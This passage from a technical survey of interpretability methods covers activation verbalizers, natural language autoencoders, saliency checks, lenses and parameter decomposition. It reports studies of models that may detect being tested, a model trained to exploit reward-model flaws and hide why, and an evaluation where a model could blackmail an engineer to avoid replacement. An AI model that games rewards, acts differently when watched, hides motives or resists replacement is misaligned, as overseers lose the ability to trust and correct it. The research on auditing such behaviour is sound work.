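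Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from one layer's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. This did about as well as LIT on most tasks. So a good score on this benchmark may show only that the activations still contain the input, which the researcher already had.

The baseline has the same purpose as the control tasks for probes, but it cannot show what a verbalizer does when its own knowledge differs from the target's. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In one version, the attributes fitted the social associations of the person's name. They shuffled these attributes in a second version and used invented ones in a third.

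LIT named the right country 72% of the time on the first version and 3% of the time on the shuffled version. When the verbalizers read a target trained on the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original, stereotypical pairings better than the shuffled pairings the target had learned.

The version with invented attributes allows a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can choose which of the two models learns the facts. These are accuracies averaged over the six attributes:

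| Target trained on the facts | Verbalizer trained on the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence against the verbalizer than they seem, because the answers were made-up words it had never seen. The other two rows are a more serious problem. Their accuracy was about the same whether or not the target had learned the facts, so most of the correct answers must have come from the verbalizer. Some were probably guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values in the larger dataset used to train the verbalizers. Patchscopes also had an advantage, because it produced one answer per layer and scored a success if any was right.

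After seeing an earlier version of this test, Karvonen and colleagues built their own with shuffled real-world attributes. The prompt gave only a person's name, and the oracle had not been trained on the fine-tuned target. With the open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained verbalizer and about 14% for the full oracle. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

That is some privileged information, and it suggests that broader training helps. The test may also be unfairly hard, because the facts may not have been in the targets' activations in any robust form. The targets correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

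### Oracles that learn to ignore something

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that when an oracle trained on the original model reads a fine-tuned copy badly, training it on activations from that copy can make its readings worse. They fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained oracles on activations from different copies, using the same questions each time.

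| Activations used to train the oracle | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% |

These figures are for copies that were trained only on secret-word conversations and would give hints. When the copies were also trained to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

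The oracle still had the information, since a linear probe on its own activations could identify the secret word far better than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the fine-tuned changes from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle, the probability it gave to the right word rose again. They also trained a model with two secrets, leaf and moon, and found that the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" while still detecting "moon".

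A likely reason is that the word was present in all the activations from that copy but hardly ever helped to answer a training question, so an oracle could ignore it without doing worse in training. If so, the blind spot is an ordinary result of free fitting. Auditors want to find hidden goals that influence a model all the time, but an oracle's failure to mention such a goal is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

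### Natural language autoencoders

Questions with known answers cover only what researchers already know how to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a training method that doesn't need known answers. It trains two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor is trained to reproduce h from z alone. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from and adds a linear map at the end.

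The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, with every activation scaled to length 1:

loss = E‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the texts that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect.

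This loss does not require the text to be true. Suppose an activation is 1 when the input is about cats and −1 when it is about dogs. A verbalizer could write "dogs" for 1 and "cats" for −1, and a reconstructor could learn to reverse the code. The loss would be zero even though every explanation was false. The verbalizer could also add "the user is called James" to every text without increasing the loss, because the reconstructor can learn to ignore it.

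The verbalizer's words stay close to their usual meanings mainly because of how its training starts. Without preparation, it wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read many text snippets and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this warm start, the reconstructions explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance, and joint training raised this to 0.6–0.8. A penalty on the divergence between probability distributions also helped keep the text readable.

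The warm start raises the reporter problem again in a different form. Opus saw only the text, not the activation, so the verbalizer first learns to predict Opus's guesses about the target. Joint training then rewards whatever improves reconstruction, which may or may not teach the verbalizer to translate the activation rather than predict those guesses.

### Evidence that the descriptions carry information

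The two models might develop a private code, in which the words carry information that a human reader cannot see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or changing the order of the points lowered the variance explained only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training, so most of the information seems to be in what the text means. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to a short summary lowered the variance explained more, but those changes also remove information.

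Another concern is that the verbalizer merely recovers the input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the released verbalizers vectors that no input had produced. For the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". Across four models and about 30,000 analogies, 80–87% of descriptions contained the fourth word (here, "queen") when the activations came from the words themselves. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The rate was still 77–82% for analogies where the verbalizer never produced the fourth word from the third word's activation alone. The verbalizers were therefore responding to the vector and not just naming an associated word.

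The reconstructor also makes it possible to intervene on the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked for a rhyming couplet. Opus normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text mentioned rabbits already at the line break. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

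Δ = reconstructor(edited text) − reconstructor(original text)

Adding Δ to the activation at the line break, at a large enough scale, stopped Opus from ending with "rabbit". The new rhyme was "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a direction that changes what the target does. It is weaker evidence that the original text described a plan correctly, because pushing an activation from "rabbit" towards "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the activation contained no plan.

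A second experiment addresses the simpler worry that putting "mouse" in the edit just makes that word more likely. Opus had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one activation and added the resulting difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. Because the edit did not contain the answer, this is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

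### Whether a model suspects a test

Anthropic wants to use these explanations to find information that a model represents but that does not appear in its output. An important case is whether the model detects that it is being tested, since it might then behave better than in real use. Nobody can observe this directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect whether the model detects a test and checked whether the explanations changed too.

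The researchers took 50 random positions from each of Opus's responses and flagged the response if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never mentioned a test in its own words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives a rate of 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding. The rate was below 1% in ordinary use of Claude's website.

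As expected, adding a direction associated with being tested to Opus's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts to sound more like real requests also lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within the noise.

These results are consistent with a verbalizer that translates what Opus represents, but a predictor could produce much of the same pattern. Test prompts look different from real ones, and because the verbalizer is a copy of Opus, it could recognise a familiar benchmark from its traces in the activation. More realistic prompts would make that harder. The added direction is better evidence, because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. It shows that the verbalizer can detect such a direction when researchers add it, but not that Opus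 forms the same suspicion by itself.

The rates also cannot serve as probabilities. In one evaluation, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and the explanations mentioned a test less often than Opus openly did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare conditions.

### Finding a hidden motive

The autoencoder's practical test was an audit of a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 such flaws, then trained it to act on 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide the reason. An automated auditor had to discover that the model had learned that these habits exploited reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to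 the model's training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The autoencoder was not trained on the invented documents, but both its halves started as copies of the model that was. Some explanations mentioned the Oxford study even for general prompts, which could be because the activation contained the idea or because the verbalizer retained information from the documents. The difference may not matter to an auditor, since a copy of the model is a legitimate place to look for what the model has learned, but it matters to anyone who cites the text as a description of a particular activation.

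There is some evidence that the activation played a part. An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and earlier work had found no feature for reward-model flaws at later layers. If the verbalizer drew only on memory, its output should depend less on the layer. The result also differs from the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found, because the autoencoder generally mentioned reward models more often as it trained on the altered model's activations. Training lets an oracle ignore anything its questions don't cover, whereas it gives an autoencoder some reason to mention whatever helps distinguish one activation from another.

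The explanations were most convincing when they led to something the researchers could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Explanations referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the answer began, and in one conversation even before the word "vodka" appeared. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated answers. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and Opus reported 491 without comment. The explanations suggested it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

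### False claims that training does not remove

Many statements in the explanations are wrong. The researchers can catch some of these errors by checking the explanations against the input text. In the rhyme example, one explanation quoted a line, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the prompt. Another explanation, for a passage on Korean history, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

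Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model judge whether such claims were true throughout training. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. Other measures improved, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the share of classification questions that a grader could answer from Opus's explanations rose from 83% to 86%.

The explanations were right about the general theme of a text more often than about names or quotations, and even their false statements were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several nearby positions were also more reliable. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the explanations and try to confirm anything important by other means. This is sensible, but these patterns were found in claims about the input. Nobody has shown that they also hold for claims about what a model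 plans or believes, which are the claims an auditor needs.

On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims with the reconstructor. False claims that were close to the subject also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, presumably because they still convey the theme.

In the single-author draft *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured this weakness on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each of several explanations into a vector, and the test was which vector came closest to the real activation. The right explanation won all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described other conversations. When the alternatives were copies of the right explanation with one claim changed, it won only 60.2% (95% interval 47.1% to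 72.8%), compared with 50% expected by chance.

One of these copies differed by a single word, with "copyright" in place of "trademark". Changes of this kind increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation, already about 22 degrees, by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a false claim.

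The training loss explains this. Two conversations differ in many ways, so a description that gets the theme right is enough to tell their activations apart. Training never compares a true description of an activation with a slightly false one. Denamganaï calls telling the activations apart identification and telling the descriptions apart discrimination, and suggests adding discrimination to the training objective.

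The experiment used only 35 conversations for the one-claim comparison and assumed that the original explanations were true. Such explanations contain many false claims, so both versions of some changed claims were probably false, which would pull the result towards 50%. But the test compared each description with the real activation, an advantage a human reader does not have.

### Separating the reading from the answering

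Another response to false claims is to make the verbalizer's work easier to inspect. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two models. The first tries to write out the original input from an activation, without seeing any question. The second answers questions from that text alone. If an answer is wrong, the researcher can check whether the mistake was already in the text.

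Zhao and colleagues trained the first model to reproduce its inputs and then to prefer reconstructions that supported correct answers and preserved names and numbers. This training improved accuracy over the best earlier verbalizer by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist of a text and 9.3 points on questions about details. They also report that the model invented patients' names much less often when reading activations from clinical summaries.

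The improvement also made the outputs more repetitive. In one of the best versions, more than a third consisted largely of repeated phrases. The larger limitation is that the method reduces errors about the input, so a perfect version would return the text that the researcher had fed in. Li and colleagues had already shown that accuracy about the input is a poor test of whether a verbalizer reveals anything about the target.

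### Explaining oneself

All the main methods here use a copy of the target as the verbalizer. One practical reason is that a copy already computes with activations in the same format. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a model has privileged access to its own workings. In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues (not the group that tested invented biographies) trained models to explain features of their activations and to predict the effects of swapping activations. Karvonen and colleagues report that Li's group found models explained their own computations better than a different model could.

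Training a model to predict the effect of a swap avoids part of the reporter problem, because the correct answers come from running the experiment on the target and not from people's possibly mistaken beliefs. A model that correctly predicts the effects of many new swaps has learned something about how the target works, but its predictions still need checking on swaps unlike those it trained on.

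Other comparisons between self-explanation and explanation by another model have given mixed results. When Li and colleagues used Ministral to read Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy fell from 79% to 0% on currencies and from 84% to 20% on athletes' sports, but Ministral may simply have been unable to use activations in Llama's format. Zhao and colleagues trained an adapter to convert Llama's activations for a smaller Qwen model. Before the preference training, Llama was better than Qwen at recovering the input, with overall scores of 0.458 and 0.389. Afterwards, Qwen did about as well as Llama, with scores of 0.624 and 0.608.

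Using a copy also has a disadvantage. If the verbalizer and target have the same knowledge, a correct answer could have come from either. The invented biographies were informative only because the researchers gave the facts to just one of the models. Using a different model as the verbalizer would make the two sources easier to separate, but that model would initially be worse at reading the activations.

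## Reading gradients and weights without free fitting

Every method so far trains or fits something. The strict form of the requirement allows only a fixed rule, and the simplest such rule uses gradients. The gradient of a network's score S at an input x is a list of slopes, one for each input:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A program calculates the gradient from the weights, much as in training, but without changing them. For the target 3·x1, the gradient is (3, 0), so it identifies the right input even if x1 = x2 in all the data. For an image classifier, the gradient has one slope per pixel, and researchers display the slopes as a picture called a saliency map. The bright pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most.

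But slopes describe only small changes. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output to 0. Integrated gradients instead average the slope along the path from a baseline, usually zero, to the input, and multiply by the distance. Here the average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, which gives 1, the whole output.

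Guided backpropagation changes the gradient by replacing negative values with zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. For 3·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x2) at (1, 1), the true gradient is (3, −2), but guided backpropagation returns (3, 0). Its maps look cleaner, but in this example it assigns zero to x2, an input that lowers the score.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back. After each stage they recomputed the map for the same photograph. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot.

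The plain gradient changed, as did GradCAM, which uses slopes at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture throughout, even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the signs in the map were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible much later.

The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the map is zero there whatever the gradient is, and even a random network's map will show the digit.

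In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. Networks trained on the shuffled labels memorised them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

The maps that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained this for a network with one convolutional layer. The slope at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern differs between edges and uniform areas. The edges in the map therefore come from the network's architecture, whatever its weights.

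So a procedure can involve no fitting and still reveal very little about the model. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, since a picture made by scrambling the weights would change at every stage without explaining anything.

Later work also made failing the test less conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. The researchers built pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so they knew what a good map should highlight. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, and the researchers saw no reason in the test to prefer one method to the other. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original result, since all the methods that left the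 gradient unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

These findings are compatible because guided backpropagation can show which of two objects matters and also produce the same image of a bird for a trained network and a random one. Researchers still use the comparison with a random network as a test, for instance on a new image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The test can rule out a map for a particular kind of image, but it can't show that a map is reliable.

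### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

Language models offer another fixed rule. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running list of activations, and after the last layer an output matrix, W_U, turns the list into a score for every word-piece in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix early, to the activations h of a middle layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(h))

Here norm is the model's own rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words, but it makes sense only if the middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose a middle layer stores the evidence for "Paris" in its first activation and the evidence for "Rome" in its second, and a later layer swaps them. The logit lens will show "Rome" when the model is about to write "Paris".

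The tuned lens corrects for this with a trained matrix A and offset b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(A·h + b))

Training adjusts A and b so that the lens predicts the model's final output. In the example, A would learn the swap. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the tuned lens improves substantially on the logit lens. For one sample text on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21, where the logit lens gave none.

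Like a probe, though, the tuned lens can use anything in h that predicts the output, including information that the model's later layers don't use. Belrose and colleagues checked for this and report that the features with the most influence on the lens also influence the model. This is the right sort of check, but it supports the lens in general more than it supports any single reading.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a correction that requires no training, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens replaces A with a table of average slopes:

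J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U·norm(J·h))

For each of 1,000 prompts, they calculate how a small change in h at one position would alter the last layer's activations at that position and all later ones. They then average over positions and prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. No step minimises an error, so the readout itself contains no trained part. If the later layers compute 3·h1, J gives a slope of 3 for h1 and 0 for every other activation, however closely they are correlated with h1. (Olah's Jacobian matching uses slopes too, but as a training target.)

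The difference matters most when the model works through steps that don't appear in its output. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while evaluating 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" in middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Gurnee and colleagues report that on prompts with such unwritten steps, the tuned lens tends to show the model's eventual output instead, which is what it is trained to predict.

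Averaging can also hide a real dependence. Suppose the later layers compute |h|. The slope is 1 when h is positive and −1 when it is negative, so over balanced data the average is 0, and the lens shows no effect even though the output depends entirely on h. Gurnee and colleagues average on purpose, to find what an activation makes the model more likely to output across many contexts, but the average misses effects that reverse from one context to another. The lens also covers only concepts that are single word-pieces, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

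The researchers do use some fitting to get a short list of the concepts in an activation. They search for up to about 25 of the lens's directions whose weighted sum comes close to it. Because there are more directions than activations, many different sums could give the same activation, and the researchers choose among them by requiring a short list. They call the set of all sums of so few directions the J-space.

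The paper's larger claim is that the J-space works like a "global workspace", a neuroscience term for a shared store that many processes in the brain can read. Testing this requires interventions. In one, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and swapped in the representation of another item. They split each representation into its J-space part, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. With both changes scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

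As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, some advantage was inevitable because the lens's directions are defined by their effect on the output. The result is good evidence that these directions control what the model reports, but weaker evidence about the computation in the rest of the activation. Outside Anthropic, *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

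### Splitting a layer exactly

Slopes describe a network near particular inputs, because functions such as ReLU make each unit's effect depend on the input. A bilinear layer has no such function, so its weights can be rewritten in a form that holds everywhere. The layer applies two tables of weights, W and V, to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

h = (W·x) ⊙ (V·x)

Any weighted sum of the entries of h is then a sum of products of two inputs:

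output = Σ Bᵢⱼ·xᵢ·xⱼ

We can calculate the table B directly from the weights and make it symmetric. One such table for each output, stacked together, forms a three-dimensional array (a tensor) that describes the whole layer. Standard linear algebra splits each table into eigenvectors q, which are perpendicular directions in the input, and eigenvalues λ, which give their strengths:

output = Σ λₖ·(qₖ·x)²

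Take a layer with one unit that multiplies x1 by x2. Its B has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives

x1·x2 = ¼·(x1 + x2)² − ¼·(x1 − x2)²

At (3, 1), the right-hand side is 4 − 1 = 3. At (1, 0), it is ¼ − ¼ = 0. The formula is correct for every input, on or off the distribution, and finding it required no data.

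The eigendecomposition still leaves some choices open. The layer multiplies two numbers, but the eigendecomposition expresses that product as a difference of two squares. Both descriptions are exact, and the outputs give no reason to call either one the mechanism. When two eigenvalues are equal, even the eigenvectors aren't unique. For example, x1² + x2² equals ½·(x1 + x2)² + ½·(x1 − x2)², and any other perpendicular pair of directions also works.

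The weights also don't show which parts the data ever use. If x1 always equals x2 in the data, the second square in the example is always zero. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, which a table of pairs can't describe. Most language models also have other kinds of layers, for which no equally simple exact form exists.

### Components that must add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition applies to ordinary networks. It uses training, but the parts it finds must add up to the target's own weights. For each weight matrix W,

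W = Σ u_c·v_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent reads one direction in its input, v_c, and writes one direction to its output, u_c. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so by definition the subcomponents and Δ add up to exactly W. There can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns, and infinitely many sets of them have the right sum.

To choose among those sets, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for components that give the shortest description of what the network uses on each input. A setting called α controls how finely the network is divided. At α = 0, all the components merge, and the "explanation" is the original network.

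*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a more scalable version. It trains a second network to predict an importance g, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent on each input. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and checks that the output stays the same. A subcomponent must therefore stay at full strength if g is 1, but can have any strength from zero to full if g is 0. The method succeeded on all the toy models from the earlier paper and on two harder ones where the earlier method struggled. Researchers already knew the right components for these models.

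Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model. Their method, VPD, has a loss with five terms:

loss = β₁·(worst-case error) + β₂·(random error) + β₃·(importance) + β₄·(frequency) + β₅·(size of Δ)

Both errors measure how far the output moves when the strengths change. The random error draws the strengths at random from the permitted ranges, while the worst-case error uses an adversarial search to find the permitted strengths that move the output most. The importance term keeps the values of g small, so that few subcomponents count as necessary for each input. The frequency term discourages subcomponents that perform several unrelated functions, by giving a larger penalty to one that is important half the time than to two that are each important a quarter of the time.

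Requiring the components to sum to the target's weights would rule out very little by itself, as Bushnaq and colleagues show with a lookup table. The table has a separate component for every training example, chosen to give the right output on that example, and one last component that makes the total equal the target's weights. If we mark only the matching component as important for each example, the decomposition has perfect outputs and the right sum, but it contains nothing about how the target works. The changing strengths exclude this decomposition, because components for other examples will spoil the output if they can be partly on.

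They tested VPD on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. The table gives the model's prediction loss without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training the target had completed when it had the same loss.

| Subcomponents | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
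| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random permitted strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The subcomponents add up to something very close to the original, but the few marked as important on each input perform like a model with much less training.

The worst-case test shows a more serious weakness. The divergence from the target's output was 0.83 with 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 with 80 steps, and 40.2 with 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can combine traces of noise from many unused parts, but they can't say how much robustness is enough. They expect much more is achievable.

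A stricter test also changes the explanation of a single behaviour. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">". The researchers could reproduce this prediction while keeping only 14 subcomponents. That set failed completely once an adversary could vary the strengths of the other subcomponents, and the version that survived this test was far more intricate. The 14 still included real parts of the mechanism, since removing two of them from the original model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046.

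### What the sum secures

The constraint does not rule out the mistake in the first section's example, where the target's weights are (3, 0) and x1 = x2 in all the data. Suppose VPD splits the weights into A = (0, 3) and B = (3, −3), which correctly sum to (3, 0). On the data, B outputs 3·x1 − 3·x2 = 0, so changing its strength has no effect, even in an adversarial search. All five loss terms are as low as they are for the correct answer, a single component (3, 0). VPD could therefore mark A as important and B as unimportant, repeating the earlier mistake of concluding that the target uses x2.

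But B is still on the list. Adding A and B gives the right output at (1, 0), where the surrogate 3·x2 is wrong. The constraint ensures that the full set of parts computes what the target computes on every input, but not that the parts are the right ones or that the importance values hold on unfamiliar inputs. Those values come from a trained network, and only the tests check them against the target.

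Using the target's own weights seems to help when conditions change. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output. When all four transcoders received clean activations from the original model, as in training, the best of them raised the prediction loss by only 0.18. When each received activations already altered by the ones before it, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition. The transcoders did better than VPD under their training conditions, but part of what they had learned was specific to those conditions.

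VPD's results vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it several times from different random starts and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions written and 0.52 for the directions read, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. The researchers doubt that a network has a single correct set of mechanisms and suggest that many decompositions might be equally faithful. If they are right, a claim that the network "has" a particular component needs support from more than one run.

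Interventions can provide some of that support. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", and changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete them as ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects. They say they chose a favourable case, and a conventional fine-tuning method did better when it had 947 examples.

It is not yet clear whether VPD works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried it on one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one from another subcomponent, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, where guessing would give 20%. With the alternative that Cao and colleagues propose, it was right 62% of the time for Gemma and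 57% for Qwen.

The rival method is easier to train partly because its requirements are weaker. It ties each component to a feature of the activations, like those a sparse autoencoder finds, and requires the active components to reproduce the matrix's output on the training data. Its loss does not require the components to sum to the weights. In the example with x1 = x2, it could return (0, 3) alone, without the leftover B that would reveal the error. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, so the method, like a transcoder, has some freedom to find a different mechanism.

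They do offer evidence from interventions. For a chosen feature in Qwen, they removed from the weights the components that seemed to affect it most. The change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. This supports the rival method's components more directly than readable labels would. It is weaker evidence against VPD, because Bushnaq and colleagues say VPD usually needs its learning rates and loss weights adjusted for each new model.

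## Deducing a network's behaviour from its weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the target's own weights, but researchers still judge the parts by running them on sample texts. ARC wants to calculate a network's average behaviour over a range of inputs from the weights, without assuming that untried inputs resemble the tried ones. Its researchers used to call a program that does this a heuristic estimator, because it returns a best guess rather than a proof. They now prefer "mechanistic" and "deductive".

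Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, calls reasoning deductive if it works from the structure of a thing to its other properties, and inductive if it generalises from observed cases. Mathematicians use both when they lack a proof. Computers have confirmed that every even number from 4 up to 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two primes, which is an inductive reason to think that larger even numbers are too. The usual argument that there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by 2) is deductive. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/log N. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about N/(log N)² such pairs up to N, which grows without limit as N increases.

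ARC applies the distinction to networks with a test case. Suppose we want a network's average output over all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. A rough calculation from the weights gives an estimate of 0 and no other information. We then run the network on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time.

| Method | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 1 |
| Deductive, expecting 0 elsewhere | 0.0001 |
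| Deductive, expecting ½ elsewhere | 0.50005 |
| Deductive, with a reason why every output is 1 | 1 |

The second estimate is 100/2²⁰, which counts the 100 ones and assigns 0 to every other input. The third follows Wu, who uses a default of ½ for a circuit that can only return 0 or 1. The 100 runs have little effect on either estimate.

An estimate of 0.0001 looks perverse, and anyone who had to bet would choose 1. Wu grants that inductive arguments are often more convincing. But someone who answers 1 from samples has inferred only that something makes the outputs equal 1. They don't know what it is, so they can't tell which inputs might be exceptions. ARC's rule is that an estimator may not apply a result from one input to another without a reason that links them. For example, an estimator given the fact that the last layer multiplies everything by 0 and adds 1 can answer 1 without running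 the network. The formula 3·x2 in the first section broke this rule, because its only support at (1, 0) was agreement on other inputs.

Removing the randomness from a method doesn't make it deductive. ARC offers "no random or pseudorandom sampling" as a rule of thumb but admits it isn't entirely correct, and Wu explains why. A pseudorandom generator is a program whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If we choose the test inputs with such a generator and average over all its possible starting values, the estimate will be the same every time. But it still relies on the assumption that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones, as does an estimate based on the first 100 inputs in numerical order.

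A deductive method can run the network. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a rough calculation predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If an explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can cover every case by running the circuit on all 1,024 settings of those bits. If it has time for only 512 runs, it should count the results of those and assume that half of the remaining 512 settings output 1.

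### Guessing that things are unrelated

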